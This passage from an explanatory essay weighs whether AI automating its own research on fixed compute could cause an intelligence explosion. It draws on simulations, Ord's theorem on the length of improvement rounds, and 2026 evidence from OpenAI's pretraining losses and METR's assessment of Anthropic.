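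The steady fall in r is also an assumption, and Davidson and Houlden say it could easily be wrong in either direction. Returns might collapse much earlier if improvements required huge experiments that a fixed computer could not run. They might also stay near their present level until software was within a factor of ten of its limit, and acceleration would then last far longer. Another version of the simulation starts earlier, while AI is still gradually taking over the research. Returns are higher at that stage and the limit is further away, so the probability of ten years of progress within one year rises to 32 per cent.

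Davidson and Houlden conclude that AI progress over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as recent progress, and possibly more than ten times as fast. They rule out progress thirty times as fast unless there is a major new approach to AI. Byrnes predicts such an approach.

### Whether the burst would be an explosion

A burst that slows down could still meet Hutter's definition of an explosion if it was rapid and went far beyond human level. Three years of progress within one year is rapid by most standards. Whether the burst goes far enough depends on how much intelligence each order of magnitude adds.

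By the rough estimate of the commenter on Byrnes's essay, once AI systems match the best people, each tenfold rise in compute might add 1.2 standard deviations of human ability. If gains in effective compute have the same effect, three orders of magnitude would put AI 3.6 standard deviations above the best human. Six orders, the low end of Davidson and Houlden's range, would put it about 7 above. For comparison, the commenter puts the world's best Go player about 4.5 standard deviations above the median player.

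Davidson and Houlden describe a gain of six orders of magnitude in similar terms. AI researchers that started out as good as a top human expert would become faster and more numerous, and would also gain a lead over that expert about three times as large as the expert's lead over a median one. If these guesses are roughly right and the gain happened within a few years, it would meet Hutter's definition. The simulation's less dramatic results might not meet it, since in 43 per cent of runs AI never makes three years of progress within one year.

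Some writers define an intelligence explosion more strictly. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* describes the classic idea as a jump from the ability of one human to that of a whole civilisation within days or hours. Davidson and Houlden's results all show far slower progress.

Hutter's paper also contains a test that does not depend on any scale of intelligence. If the limit on intelligence were not far above the human level, people could record a society of software minds, play the recording in slow motion and understand what was happening. If they still could not follow it, the minds would surpass human minds in more than speed.

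## How long each round of improvement takes

The equations for accelerating software progress treat improvement as continuous, so any gain in AI ability speeds up research at once. A real AI company has to find an improvement, build it into a new system and usually train that system before it can work on the next one. Ord calls the time each cycle takes the generation time. He shows that ability cannot become infinite in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero, which he thinks is highly unlikely.

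### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

Ord starts with the continuous equation that economists usually choose:

dA/dt = k × A^p

A is the ability of the AI system and k is a constant. Ord writes the exponent p as r, but it is a different quantity from the returns to research. Growth is exponential when p is 1, and A becomes infinite in finite time when p is above 1. Davidson and Houlden's equation for a fixed machine has this form if software has no upper limit, and its p is above 1 whenever the returns to research are above 1.

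Suppose p is 2 and A starts at 1, initially growing at a rate of 1 per year. It reaches 2 after six months, 4 after nine months and 8 after ten and a half months. Each doubling takes half as long as the last, so the entire infinite series of doublings takes one year.

Growth can also stay faster than exponential forever without reaching infinity. Ord's example is

dA/dt = k × A × log A

Here the logarithm of A grows exponentially. If the logarithm doubles every year, A rises from 10 to 100 in the first year, to 10,000 in the second and to 100 million in the third. The percentage growth rate keeps rising, but A never becomes infinite in a finite time.

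An integral separates the two cases. If f(A) is the speed of improvement at ability A, the time needed to reach infinity is

T = ∫ dA / f(A), taken from the starting ability to infinity

Dividing a small gain in ability by the speed gives the time that gain takes, and the integral adds up these times over every level of ability. The speed must stay above zero at every level, or A would stop growing. If the total time is finite, A becomes infinite after time T, but if it is infinite, A eventually passes every finite level without becoming infinite in finite time.

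In the A log A case, the nth doubling takes roughly 1/n as long as the first. The doublings keep getting shorter, but their total time has no upper limit, because it grows like the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on. In that sum, 1/3 and 1/4 together exceed 1/2, as do the next four terms, the next eight, and each later group twice as long as the one before.

If improvement is continuous, growth of this kind needs a rather special equation. Raising the logarithm in A log A to any power above 1 brings back the singularity. Ord can imagine A log A arising if A is the number of AI researchers and each benefits slightly from the others' work, but he would treat it as a footnote if improvement really were continuous.

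### Improvement in separate rounds

A round of AI improvement can last months, and Ord shows that this delay affects when a singularity is possible. Feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker also happens in steps, but they are much shorter. If the two are 30 metres apart, the volume jumps about every tenth of a second, which is how long the sound takes to travel back to the microphone. Steps that short make little difference to the equations.

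He proved that a singularity occurs if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains in ability add up to infinity.

A singularity requires that the generation times add up to a finite total and that the gains add up to infinity. If the generation times add up to infinity, only a finite number of rounds can finish before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so ability is still finite on that date. If the gains add up to a finite total, ability can never exceed its starting value plus that total, however many rounds there are. Together, the two conditions are also sufficient. Suppose both hold and the generation times add up to eight months. Every round then finishes within eight months, and because their total gain has no upper limit, some round takes ability past any level you name. Ability therefore becomes infinite by the end of month eight.

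Meeting one condition by a wide margin does not make up for failing the other. If the nth round takes 1/n months, there is no singularity, however fast the gains grow. If it takes 1/n^1.01 months, there is a singularity even if the nth round adds only 1/n to ability.

Suppose the first round takes four months, each later round takes half as long as the one before, and each new system is three times as capable as the last. The table compares this case with one in which no round can take less than a month.

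| Rounds completed | Ability compared with the start | Month reached with no minimum | Month reached with a one-month minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 times | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 27 times | 7 | 7 |
| 5 | 243 times | 7.75 | 9 |
| 10 | 59,049 times | 7.99 | 14 |
| 15 | 14 million times | 7.9998 | 19 |

If rounds have no minimum length, infinitely many finish within eight months, but the fifteenth would have to take only 11 minutes. With the minimum, growth becomes exponential after the third round. Ability then triples every month, or doubles about every 19 days, and the doubling time stops shrinking.

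Shrinking doubling times do not contradict this. If every round takes a month but the gains grow from twofold to fourfold to sixteenfold, the average doubling time falls towards zero while the generation time stays the same. Ord considers an ability that grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after. If the pattern continued, ability would rise about 310-fold in a year, but it would never become infinite. Someone who saw only the rising growth rates might wrongly predict a singularity.

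Even with a minimum delay, growth may be much faster than exponential. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which cites Ord's discussion of the time between rounds, models AI research in which an improvement adds to the research workforce only after a fixed delay. The paper proves that any such delay prevents a singularity, however high the returns to research. This is because the size of the workforce during any period as long as the delay depends only on progress made before that period, and a finite workforce can make only finite progress in that time.

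Li and colleagues work through an example with a three-month delay and returns to research of 1.386, from the central estimates in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The logarithm of ability eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. At that rate, a system that had improved a thousandfold would have improved a millionfold 6.4 months later, and a trillionfold after another 6.4. The model has no limit on software improvement and no shortage of experiments, so they offer these figures as illustrations, not forecasts. They also caution that their proof does not cover systems in which some improvements take effect immediately.

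Luck would affect the dates too. In another version of the model, with no delay, improvements arrive at random but more often as ability rises. If each improvement raises ability by 1 per cent, the singularity comes between 15.5 and 17.9 months after the start in 90 per cent of cases. If each one doubles ability, the range is 9.7 to 31.9 months. The date is therefore harder to predict when progress comes from a few large breakthroughs than from many small ones, even with the same underlying feedback.

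### What limits the length of a round

Ord points out that the improvement loops in AI development take very different amounts of time. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines might take decades. Finding a better way to train a model takes months. Rewriting a scaffold, the program that gives a model its instructions and tools, can take seconds. But the fastest loops change only a small part of the system. An AI that kept redesigning its own scaffold would probably soon run out of useful changes unless the model inside it also improved.

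A company that keeps buying chips can shorten a training run by spreading it over more of them. On a fixed machine, a run takes at least as long as its number of operations divided by the machine's speed. A run that would take four months on the whole machine takes eight if experiments use half the machine's capacity.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results, adds another delay because the model cannot learn from an attempt until it is over. If the task is to improve a training method, and testing the method takes a day, each attempt takes at least a day, however fast the model thinks. The same delay occurs in experiments when the result of one determines what to try next. More computers let researchers run more of these sequences at the same time, but do not make any one sequence shorter.

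Someone also has to check that the new system works and is safe to use. In their simulation, Davidson and Houlden assume that nobody pauses development to understand a new system, make it safe or assess the legal risks. If people insisted on a month of tests for every new system, each round would take at least a month. But they could choose to shorten the tests, and competition might push them to do so.

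### Whether better software can shorten training

Eth and Davidson name training time as one of the two main obstacles to a software-only explosion. They reply that more efficient software can progressively shorten both training runs and experiments. If training efficiency doubled, a company could train an equally good model in half the time instead of training a better one.

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much the need to shorten training slows the acceleration of progress. Suppose software normally has to double five times before progress becomes twice as fast. If training also has to become twice as fast, the company needs a sixth doubling, which it uses entirely to shorten training. Progress still accelerates, but it takes about 20 per cent longer to double in speed.

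An extra doubling of software matters more when acceleration would otherwise be very fast. If one doubling would have doubled the pace, the company now needs two to do so. At Davidson and Houlden's median returns of 1.2, acceleration is slow enough that software has to double about 20 times before the pace doubles, so one extra doubling adds only 5 per cent.

Forethought also built a simple model in which AI research suddenly becomes fully automated before anyone has shortened training. In this model, an AI company spends half its compute on research and half on continually retraining its AI.

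| Doublings of software needed to double the pace | Months to a singularity without retraining | With retraining, if the first run took 30 days | With retraining, if the first run took 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

The last row also assumes that software starts out improving more than twice as fast as in the other two rows. Forethought concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months unless training runs have already become much shorter, or large gains come from improvements that need no retraining. Such improvements include better prompts, better use of tools and ways to run a finished model with less computing power.

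The table's finite dates depend on an assumption that Ord's theorem rules out for any process whose rounds have a minimum length. In Forethought's model, each day of training immediately makes the AI researchers more productive, so there are no separate rounds. The model is a reasonable guide to how much retraining slows the early stages, but it cannot show whether progress would keep accelerating once training runs are as short as they can get.

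In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden reran their simulation with a similar rule. Each time software progress becomes twice as fast, training must take half as long, and this reduction uses up one doubling of software.

| Progress achieved | Without the retraining rule | With the retraining rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years within one year | 56% | 57% |
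| 10 years within one year | 17% | 19% |
| 3 years within four months | 41% | 41% |
| 10 years within four months | 12% | 14% |

Retraining seems to make the largest bursts slightly more likely, which would be odd. Part of the difference is probably chance, because the same model without retraining gave 57 and 18 per cent for the first two rows in the main simulation. The rule also lets training runs get longer when progress slows, and the company uses the extra time to train better models.

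This variant has no minimum training time either. Davidson and Houlden had already allowed for training time when they estimated the initial jump in speed, so the rule covers only later changes. If the rule applied to the jump as well, an eightfold speed-up would require three-month training runs to shrink to about 11 days. To fit ten years of progress into four months, software progress would have to average about 60 times its recent speed, which would mean training runs of a day and a half.

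Cutting training time by a factor of 60 would take less than two of the roughly ten orders of magnitude of training efficiency gained in ten years of progress. A company could therefore give up that much efficiency if the rest of the round shrank as well. Forethought assumes that the calculations in a shorter run can still be spread over all the chips. If too many of them must run one after another, software gains will not shorten training as much, and retraining could delay an explosion considerably more.

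### Phases of growth

Because each round of improvement takes some minimum time, Ord expects an intelligence explosion to pass through four phases. At first, people do the research, and the software's ability grows exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over more of the work, the rounds get shorter and growth speeds up. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, at a much faster machine pace. Finally, growth slows and levels off as the software approaches some ceiling on its ability.

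Exponential growth at machine speed could be very fast or quite ordinary, depending on the gain from each round. If each round takes three months and doubles ability, ability grows 16-fold in a year. Monthly doublings would increase it 4,096-fold, but monthly gains of 10 per cent would increase it only about threefold.

Ord assumes that each round in this phase multiplies ability by the same factor, which he finds plausible but does not derive. In the model of Li and colleagues, the gains keep growing from round to round as long as the returns to research stay above 1, so growth remains faster than exponential even after the delay stops shrinking. An exponential phase would need something to hold the gains steady, such as improvements getting harder to find at just the right rate. If the difficulty rose faster than that, growth would slow even before ability neared a ceiling.

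*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) compares how much a gain in ability raises later research productivity with how much harder further progress has become. If the ratio of the first to the second is above 1, small gains grow from one development cycle to the next; if it is below 1, they fade. However much research a company does, a small lead can grow by at most this ratio in each cycle, so longer cycles lower the lead's maximum growth rate. With a ratio of 2 and a six-month cycle, for example, the lead can at most double every six months.

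In one of Burtsev's scenarios, change is fast even though each cycle takes six months, because the feedback is very strong. AI goes from a level he labels artificial general intelligence to one he labels superintelligence in about five and a half months, compared with 72 years without the feedback. That is less than one cycle, because gains from the previous cycle are already speeding up research. Later, as progress gets harder, the ratio falls below 1 and the acceleration ends. Burtsev chose the levels and the strength of the feedback for illustration, so the scenario is not evidence that this will happen.

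### Measures that reach infinity harmlessly

Ord warns that some measures of intelligence, such as the average time a system works between failures, could become infinite even if intelligence did not. Suppose an AI system makes 40 mistakes in every 1,000 tasks, and improvements remove ten of them each month. The average number of tasks per mistake rises from 25 to 33, then to 50, then to 100, and becomes infinite in the fourth month, when the mistakes stop. Over the same period, the system's accuracy rises from 96 to 100 per cent, by one percentage point a month.

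The infinity comes from the choice of measure, as it did with Hutter's rescaled chess score. Ord compares it to the infinity at a black hole's edge in the first mathematical description of black holes, from 1916. Physicists took decades to establish that this infinity came from the coordinates and not from anything physical.

METR's time horizon, a measure of task length, has a similar weakness. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kind of computer work tested, but it might still be worse than people at learning from few examples or having original ideas. Another system might do the same work with far less compute, or solve much harder problems. Longer time horizons also would not necessarily shorten the rounds of improvement, because they measure the length of the tasks a system can complete, not how fast it works.

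Computational efficiency could be misleading in the same way. Even with unlimited effective compute, today's training methods might not produce a system that does well on tasks whose answers nobody can reliably score. In that case, a singularity in efficiency would leave some abilities below human level.

Changing to a logarithmic scale does not affect whether there is a singularity, because if a quantity becomes infinite on some date, so does its logarithm. The change of scale can still affect whether growth is faster than exponential.

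### A faster steady rate or an explosion

The first part of Ord's path looks like a jump between Hanson's growth modes, ending in a much faster steady rate but no runaway. Burtsev's threshold resembles a phase transition because a small change in the feedback decides whether gains fade or grow. But growth is very slow just above the threshold, so crossing it need not produce a sudden, observable change.

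Whether the path is also an intelligence explosion depends on how far ability rises before it levels off. If software on a fixed machine could improve only tenfold after the rounds reached their minimum length, the fast exponential growth would soon end, leaving ability moderately higher. If it could improve a billionfold, monthly rounds that each tripled ability would take about 19 months to reach that limit, and the one-month minimum would hardly matter to people living through it.

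Ord does not present the minimum generation time as reassuring. If AI made research ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace, even if progress never accelerated again. He suggests that leading AI companies might have to report their generation times, especially for initial training and for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

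## What the records of AI companies show

Anthropic and OpenAI both reported in 2026 that AI was speeding up their research. Both companies were also adding computers quickly, so their records do not directly show how fast AI would have improved on fixed compute. Estimating that requires working out how much of the progress came from the extra computers.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

A language model first learns to predict text, a stage called pretraining. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Pretraining loss measures how wrong the predictions are:

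loss = average of −ln p

In this formula, p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of 0. Researchers measure loss on text that was not in the training data, so a model can't do well just by memorising what it was trained on. Many report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so the loss is also called "log-perplexity".

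In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, published the losses of OpenAI's models on a sample of the company's own code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and GPT-6.2 about 0.76. An unreleased model had a still lower loss. The typical probability that the models gave the right token therefore rose from 37 per cent for GPT-3.5 to 47 per cent for GPT-6.2.

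Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, measured the change of pace for METR. They fitted a line with one bend to the published losses by model release date, leaving out the unreleased model. The bend came in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterward, or 7.1 times as fast.

That ratio is so high partly because the earlier period was so slow. As the AI newsletter thezvi points out, the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except in the larger GPT-4.5. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later stages of training, especially from teaching models to reason, so some of the acceleration may come from renewed attention to pretraining.

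Steady growth in compute would not normally produce a bend like this. In the formula that Gundlach and colleagues fitted, each tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the remaining avoidable loss, so loss should fall more and more slowly. If that formula still holds, effective compute must have grown much faster in 2026 than before.

How much effective compute grew depends on the lowest loss any model could reach, which Pachocki says nobody knows. The table shows how much it would have to grow to lower the loss from GPT-4o's 0.904 to GPT-6.2's 0.76 if Gundlach's exponent for Transformers, 0.093, also applied to OpenAI's models. This assumption is generous, because the exponent comes from much smaller models and different text.

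| Lowest possible loss | Growth in effective compute |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 6-fold |
| 0.5 | about 110-fold |
| 0.6 | about 1,000-fold |

Even with a known floor, nobody outside OpenAI could divide this growth between hardware and software, because Pachocki did not publish the compute behind each model. In a footnote, he attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and "only in a smaller part to automation". He adds that AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. His account is evidence against attributing the whole acceleration to a self-improvement loop, but he does not say what better research would have achieved without the extra compute.

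The curve's shape may also be a measurement artefact, a concern that thezvi attributes to Ord. The newsletter expresses doubt about this, but notes that the sample of code is small and that OpenAI changed its tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens are longer, each one contains more to predict, so the loss per token rises even if the model predicts the text equally well. If they were 5 per cent longer, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would correspond to about 0.86 on GPT-4's scale. The tokeniser change would then account for part of the flat stretch, and the acceleration would be smaller than it looks. But the change cannot explain the steep fall in 2026, which came later.

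The choice of text matters too. A company that trained its models on more code would lower their loss on code, perhaps without improving them at anything else.

### Loss and capability

Loss also misses some software progress entirely. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to Pachocki in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. He objected that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. The Chinese news report *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (IT之家) gives his comparison of loss with scores on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

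| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern, with almost identical losses but scores of 130, 133 and 140. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also uses compute, because the model must make many attempts at each task. These gains therefore show that capability can rise a long way without better pretraining, but not that it can do so on a fixed stock of computers.

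The opposite mismatch appeared in 2026, when OpenAI's loss broke from its earlier trend but two capability indexes, the Epoch Capabilities Index and the MCI, which METR uses, did not. METR offered a possible explanation in a research note of 5 December, which Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes. Models differ in how much they gain from producing more tokens, for instance by reasoning longer, so a better base model may not improve test results by the same amount. METR presents this as a hypothesis and says it reviewed the note less thoroughly than its usual reports. Until someone resolves the mismatch, a sevenfold acceleration in loss is poor evidence that intelligence is improving seven times as fast.

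Pachocki expects the more dramatic change to come later. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems in mathematics for more than a year, and the models began to produce groundbreaking results when the company moved to one with a loss of about 0.76. He thinks pretraining research could change in a similar way as soon as 2027, because researchers have often missed simple ideas there for years. He also expects new abilities to appear at losses of 0.68 to 0.70, which OpenAI would reach five or six months after GPT-6.2 if loss kept falling at the recent rate.

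A mathematician can check a proof with very little compute, but deep learning, as Pachocki acknowledges, relies more on experiments. If computing power were fixed, researchers with many good ideas would have to wait to test them.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its employees from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main figures. Since October 2025, the AECI scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

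If AI caused between half and all of the increase, progress was 1.3 to 1.9 times as fast as it would have been without AI. But employees who used the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive.

These figures may be compatible. In Davidson and Houlden's equation, 12 times as much research labour makes software progress only 2.1 times as fast, given their median values and a fixed supply of experiments. The close match could easily be a coincidence, because the employees' estimates come from informal polls and interviews and describe the newest model rather than the whole year, and because Anthropic's supply of experiments was probably growing.

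METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This is the most useful finding for the question of fixed compute, but training compute may have kept growing at its old rate and so kept contributing to progress. Suppose that compute and software each accounted for half of the earlier progress, as Davidson and Houlden assume for the field as a whole. If compute's contribution stayed the same while total progress became 1.9 times as fast, software's contribution must have risen 2.8-fold. Without any growth in training compute, progress would then have been 1.4 times as fast as before.

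Even that calculation assumes that the software progress did not need more compute. Anthropic also uses compute for experiments and AI assistants, and a finding about training runs does not rule out faster growth in that compute. METR also saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would stop progress from accelerating further, but thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. A company that keeps buying chips may never face the shortage of experiments that would stall progress on fixed compute.

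The assessment also roughly indicates how long rounds of improvement take. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models in July, August to September, and September to October. If each was a full round, the rounds took only a month or two. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, suspects from the dates and scores that some of them are other versions of models Anthropic has released. In that case, the gaps between them would not measure how long it takes to build a successor.

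### Other explanations of the speed-up

Anthropic's Mythos models scored well above their predecessors, and a larger model size could explain part of the gain. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites leaked information that Mythos Preview belonged to a new, larger class of model. If so, part of its lead may have come from extra compute, and progress could slow once compute growth returned to trend. The public models' scores alone could be explained by a single jump at Mythos, but thezvi argues that the unreleased models rule this out because their scores kept rising quickly afterwards.

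When dprkay redrew METR's graph, a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fitted the same scores quite well. METR's judgement deserves more weight because it had data on training compute that dprkay lacked. But outsiders cannot check how METR separated the effect of a larger model from that of better methods.

A different explanation, from the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, is that Anthropic may have got the same benefit from large-scale reasoning training as OpenAI, only later. OpenAI's capability scores started to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason. Anthropic's scores didn't speed up by a similar amount until late 2025.

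Epoch AI's figures confirm the earlier speed-up. The best score on its index grew 90 per cent faster from April 2024, when few people thought AI agents were good enough to help much with research. If AI assistance were now compounding, one would expect OpenAI to have sped up again, but nostalgebraist sees no such change in the scores. However, OpenAI's loss did accelerate in 2026, so the comparison remains unsettled.

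If nostalgebraist is right, each company moved once to a faster steady rate, much like a jump between Hanson's growth modes. METR's explanation is closer to the start of a feedback loop, but a single doubling of pace over one year is consistent with either. Another doubling, without a new training method or faster growth in compute, would be evidence for a feedback loop.

METR's staff did not fully agree among themselves, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public therefore has METR's conclusions and a few figures, but not enough evidence to reproduce its reasoning.

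### Anthropic's account

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the company's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. The company warns that the figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the merged code. Claude's success rate on the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 per cent in May.

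Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated how eight times as much code would affect research. If each line was as useful as before, every economic model he tried implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. As a simple illustration, if output grew with the cube root of the amount of code, eight times as much code would double it. The result depends on the assumption that each line stayed as useful, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with him.

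Anthropic itself was more cautious, saying in its August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga (2026). It was less confident in this judgement than before because its tests were becoming too easy to measure further gains. METR concluded that the public version of the report understated the acceleration, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

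All these estimates concern the productivity of people who have AI assistants, not progress per unit of compute. A company that gives each researcher ten times as much computing power for assistants may get much more code, but a company with fixed compute would have to take that power from its experiments.

### Complete research projects

Benchmarks may overstate how much AI can contribute to frontier research. METR pointed out in July that most benchmarks of AI research have no human baseline, or one that covers only 8 or 40 hours of work. The benchmark problems are also often simpler than those at leading companies. An agent might do well on a textbook problem and still be unable to improve an algorithm that experts have refined for years.

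The "shadow evaluations" of 2026 tested AI agents on something closer to a complete project. The agents were given a research question, a budget and six days to write a paper. The researchers who did the original research rejected the agents' papers. An agent that speeds up each step of a project may still choose the wrong experiments or draw the wrong conclusions from them.

Results like this go out of date quickly. By November, OpenAI was reporting that its models had produced groundbreaking mathematics and that AI had helped design its newest systems. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR evaluators Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

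Internal company data suggest slower progress on ordinary work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares OpenAI's records of real research tasks with forecasts based on benchmarks. Between June and October, the length of task that OpenAI's models could complete with 80 per cent reliability grew much more slowly than forecast. This is consistent with his earlier estimate that the self-improvement loop is several times too weak to sustain itself. It is also compatible with METR's finding, because the AECI measures well-specified tasks, which are the parts of research that companies can speed up first.

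People still control the process by which AI improves AI. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR's view that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, but that the pace might increase further. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November that AI systems still could not create their successors but might soon be able to. Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to make later models more capable. If the company keeps to this rule, no round of improvement there can take less than two weeks.

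### Separating software from compute

To work out how a company would have done on fixed compute, outsiders would need to know how many operations each training run used and how much compute went into experiments. They could then calculate the company's progress per unit of each.

Estimates of how much software contributed to AI progress can depend heavily on how much training compute grew. dprkay puts the recent trend in Anthropic's scores at 29 points a year. If Cunningham and colleagues' rule of 4.5 points per doubling of training compute applied to these scores, that would equal a rise in effective compute of nearly 90-fold a year. Software would account for all of it if training runs had stayed the same size, for about 22-fold if they had grown fourfold a year, and for about 9-fold if they had grown tenfold. The rule comes from older models and a slightly different index, so only the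 spread between these figures is informative.

Experiment compute also helps produce software progress. Suppose a company's software doubles in efficiency once in one year and twice in the next, while its experiment compute grows fourfold. Progress has become twice as fast, but progress per unit of experiment compute has halved. With fixed compute, progress might have been slower in the second year than in the first, so the faster efficiency gains alone don't show that the feedback loop is accelerating.

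No AI company appears to publish all these figures. OpenAI has published its losses without the compute behind them. According to Kaplan, as reported by IT之家, Anthropic used less than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, and far less for many of them. 10²⁶ operations is less than five times the rough estimate for GPT-4, which came out in 2023. Since the newer models are much more capable, better software and data must account for much of the improvement.

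But the figure leaves out most of the computing Anthropic does. A million H100 chips could in principle perform 10²⁶ operations in little more than a day. If a final training run is that small a share of the company's total, the figure mainly omits experiments, synthetic data and any larger models that helped to train the released ones. Small trials with fixed budgets avoid this problem because all the computing is counted, but they cannot show what happens at the scale of a leading company.

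METR's staff saw figures for Anthropic's training compute, broken down by type of training, but the public may not see them soon. McCandlish said that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace of progress, but he defended the redactions, arguing that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. A breakdown of progress into compute and software would reveal some of what drives it.
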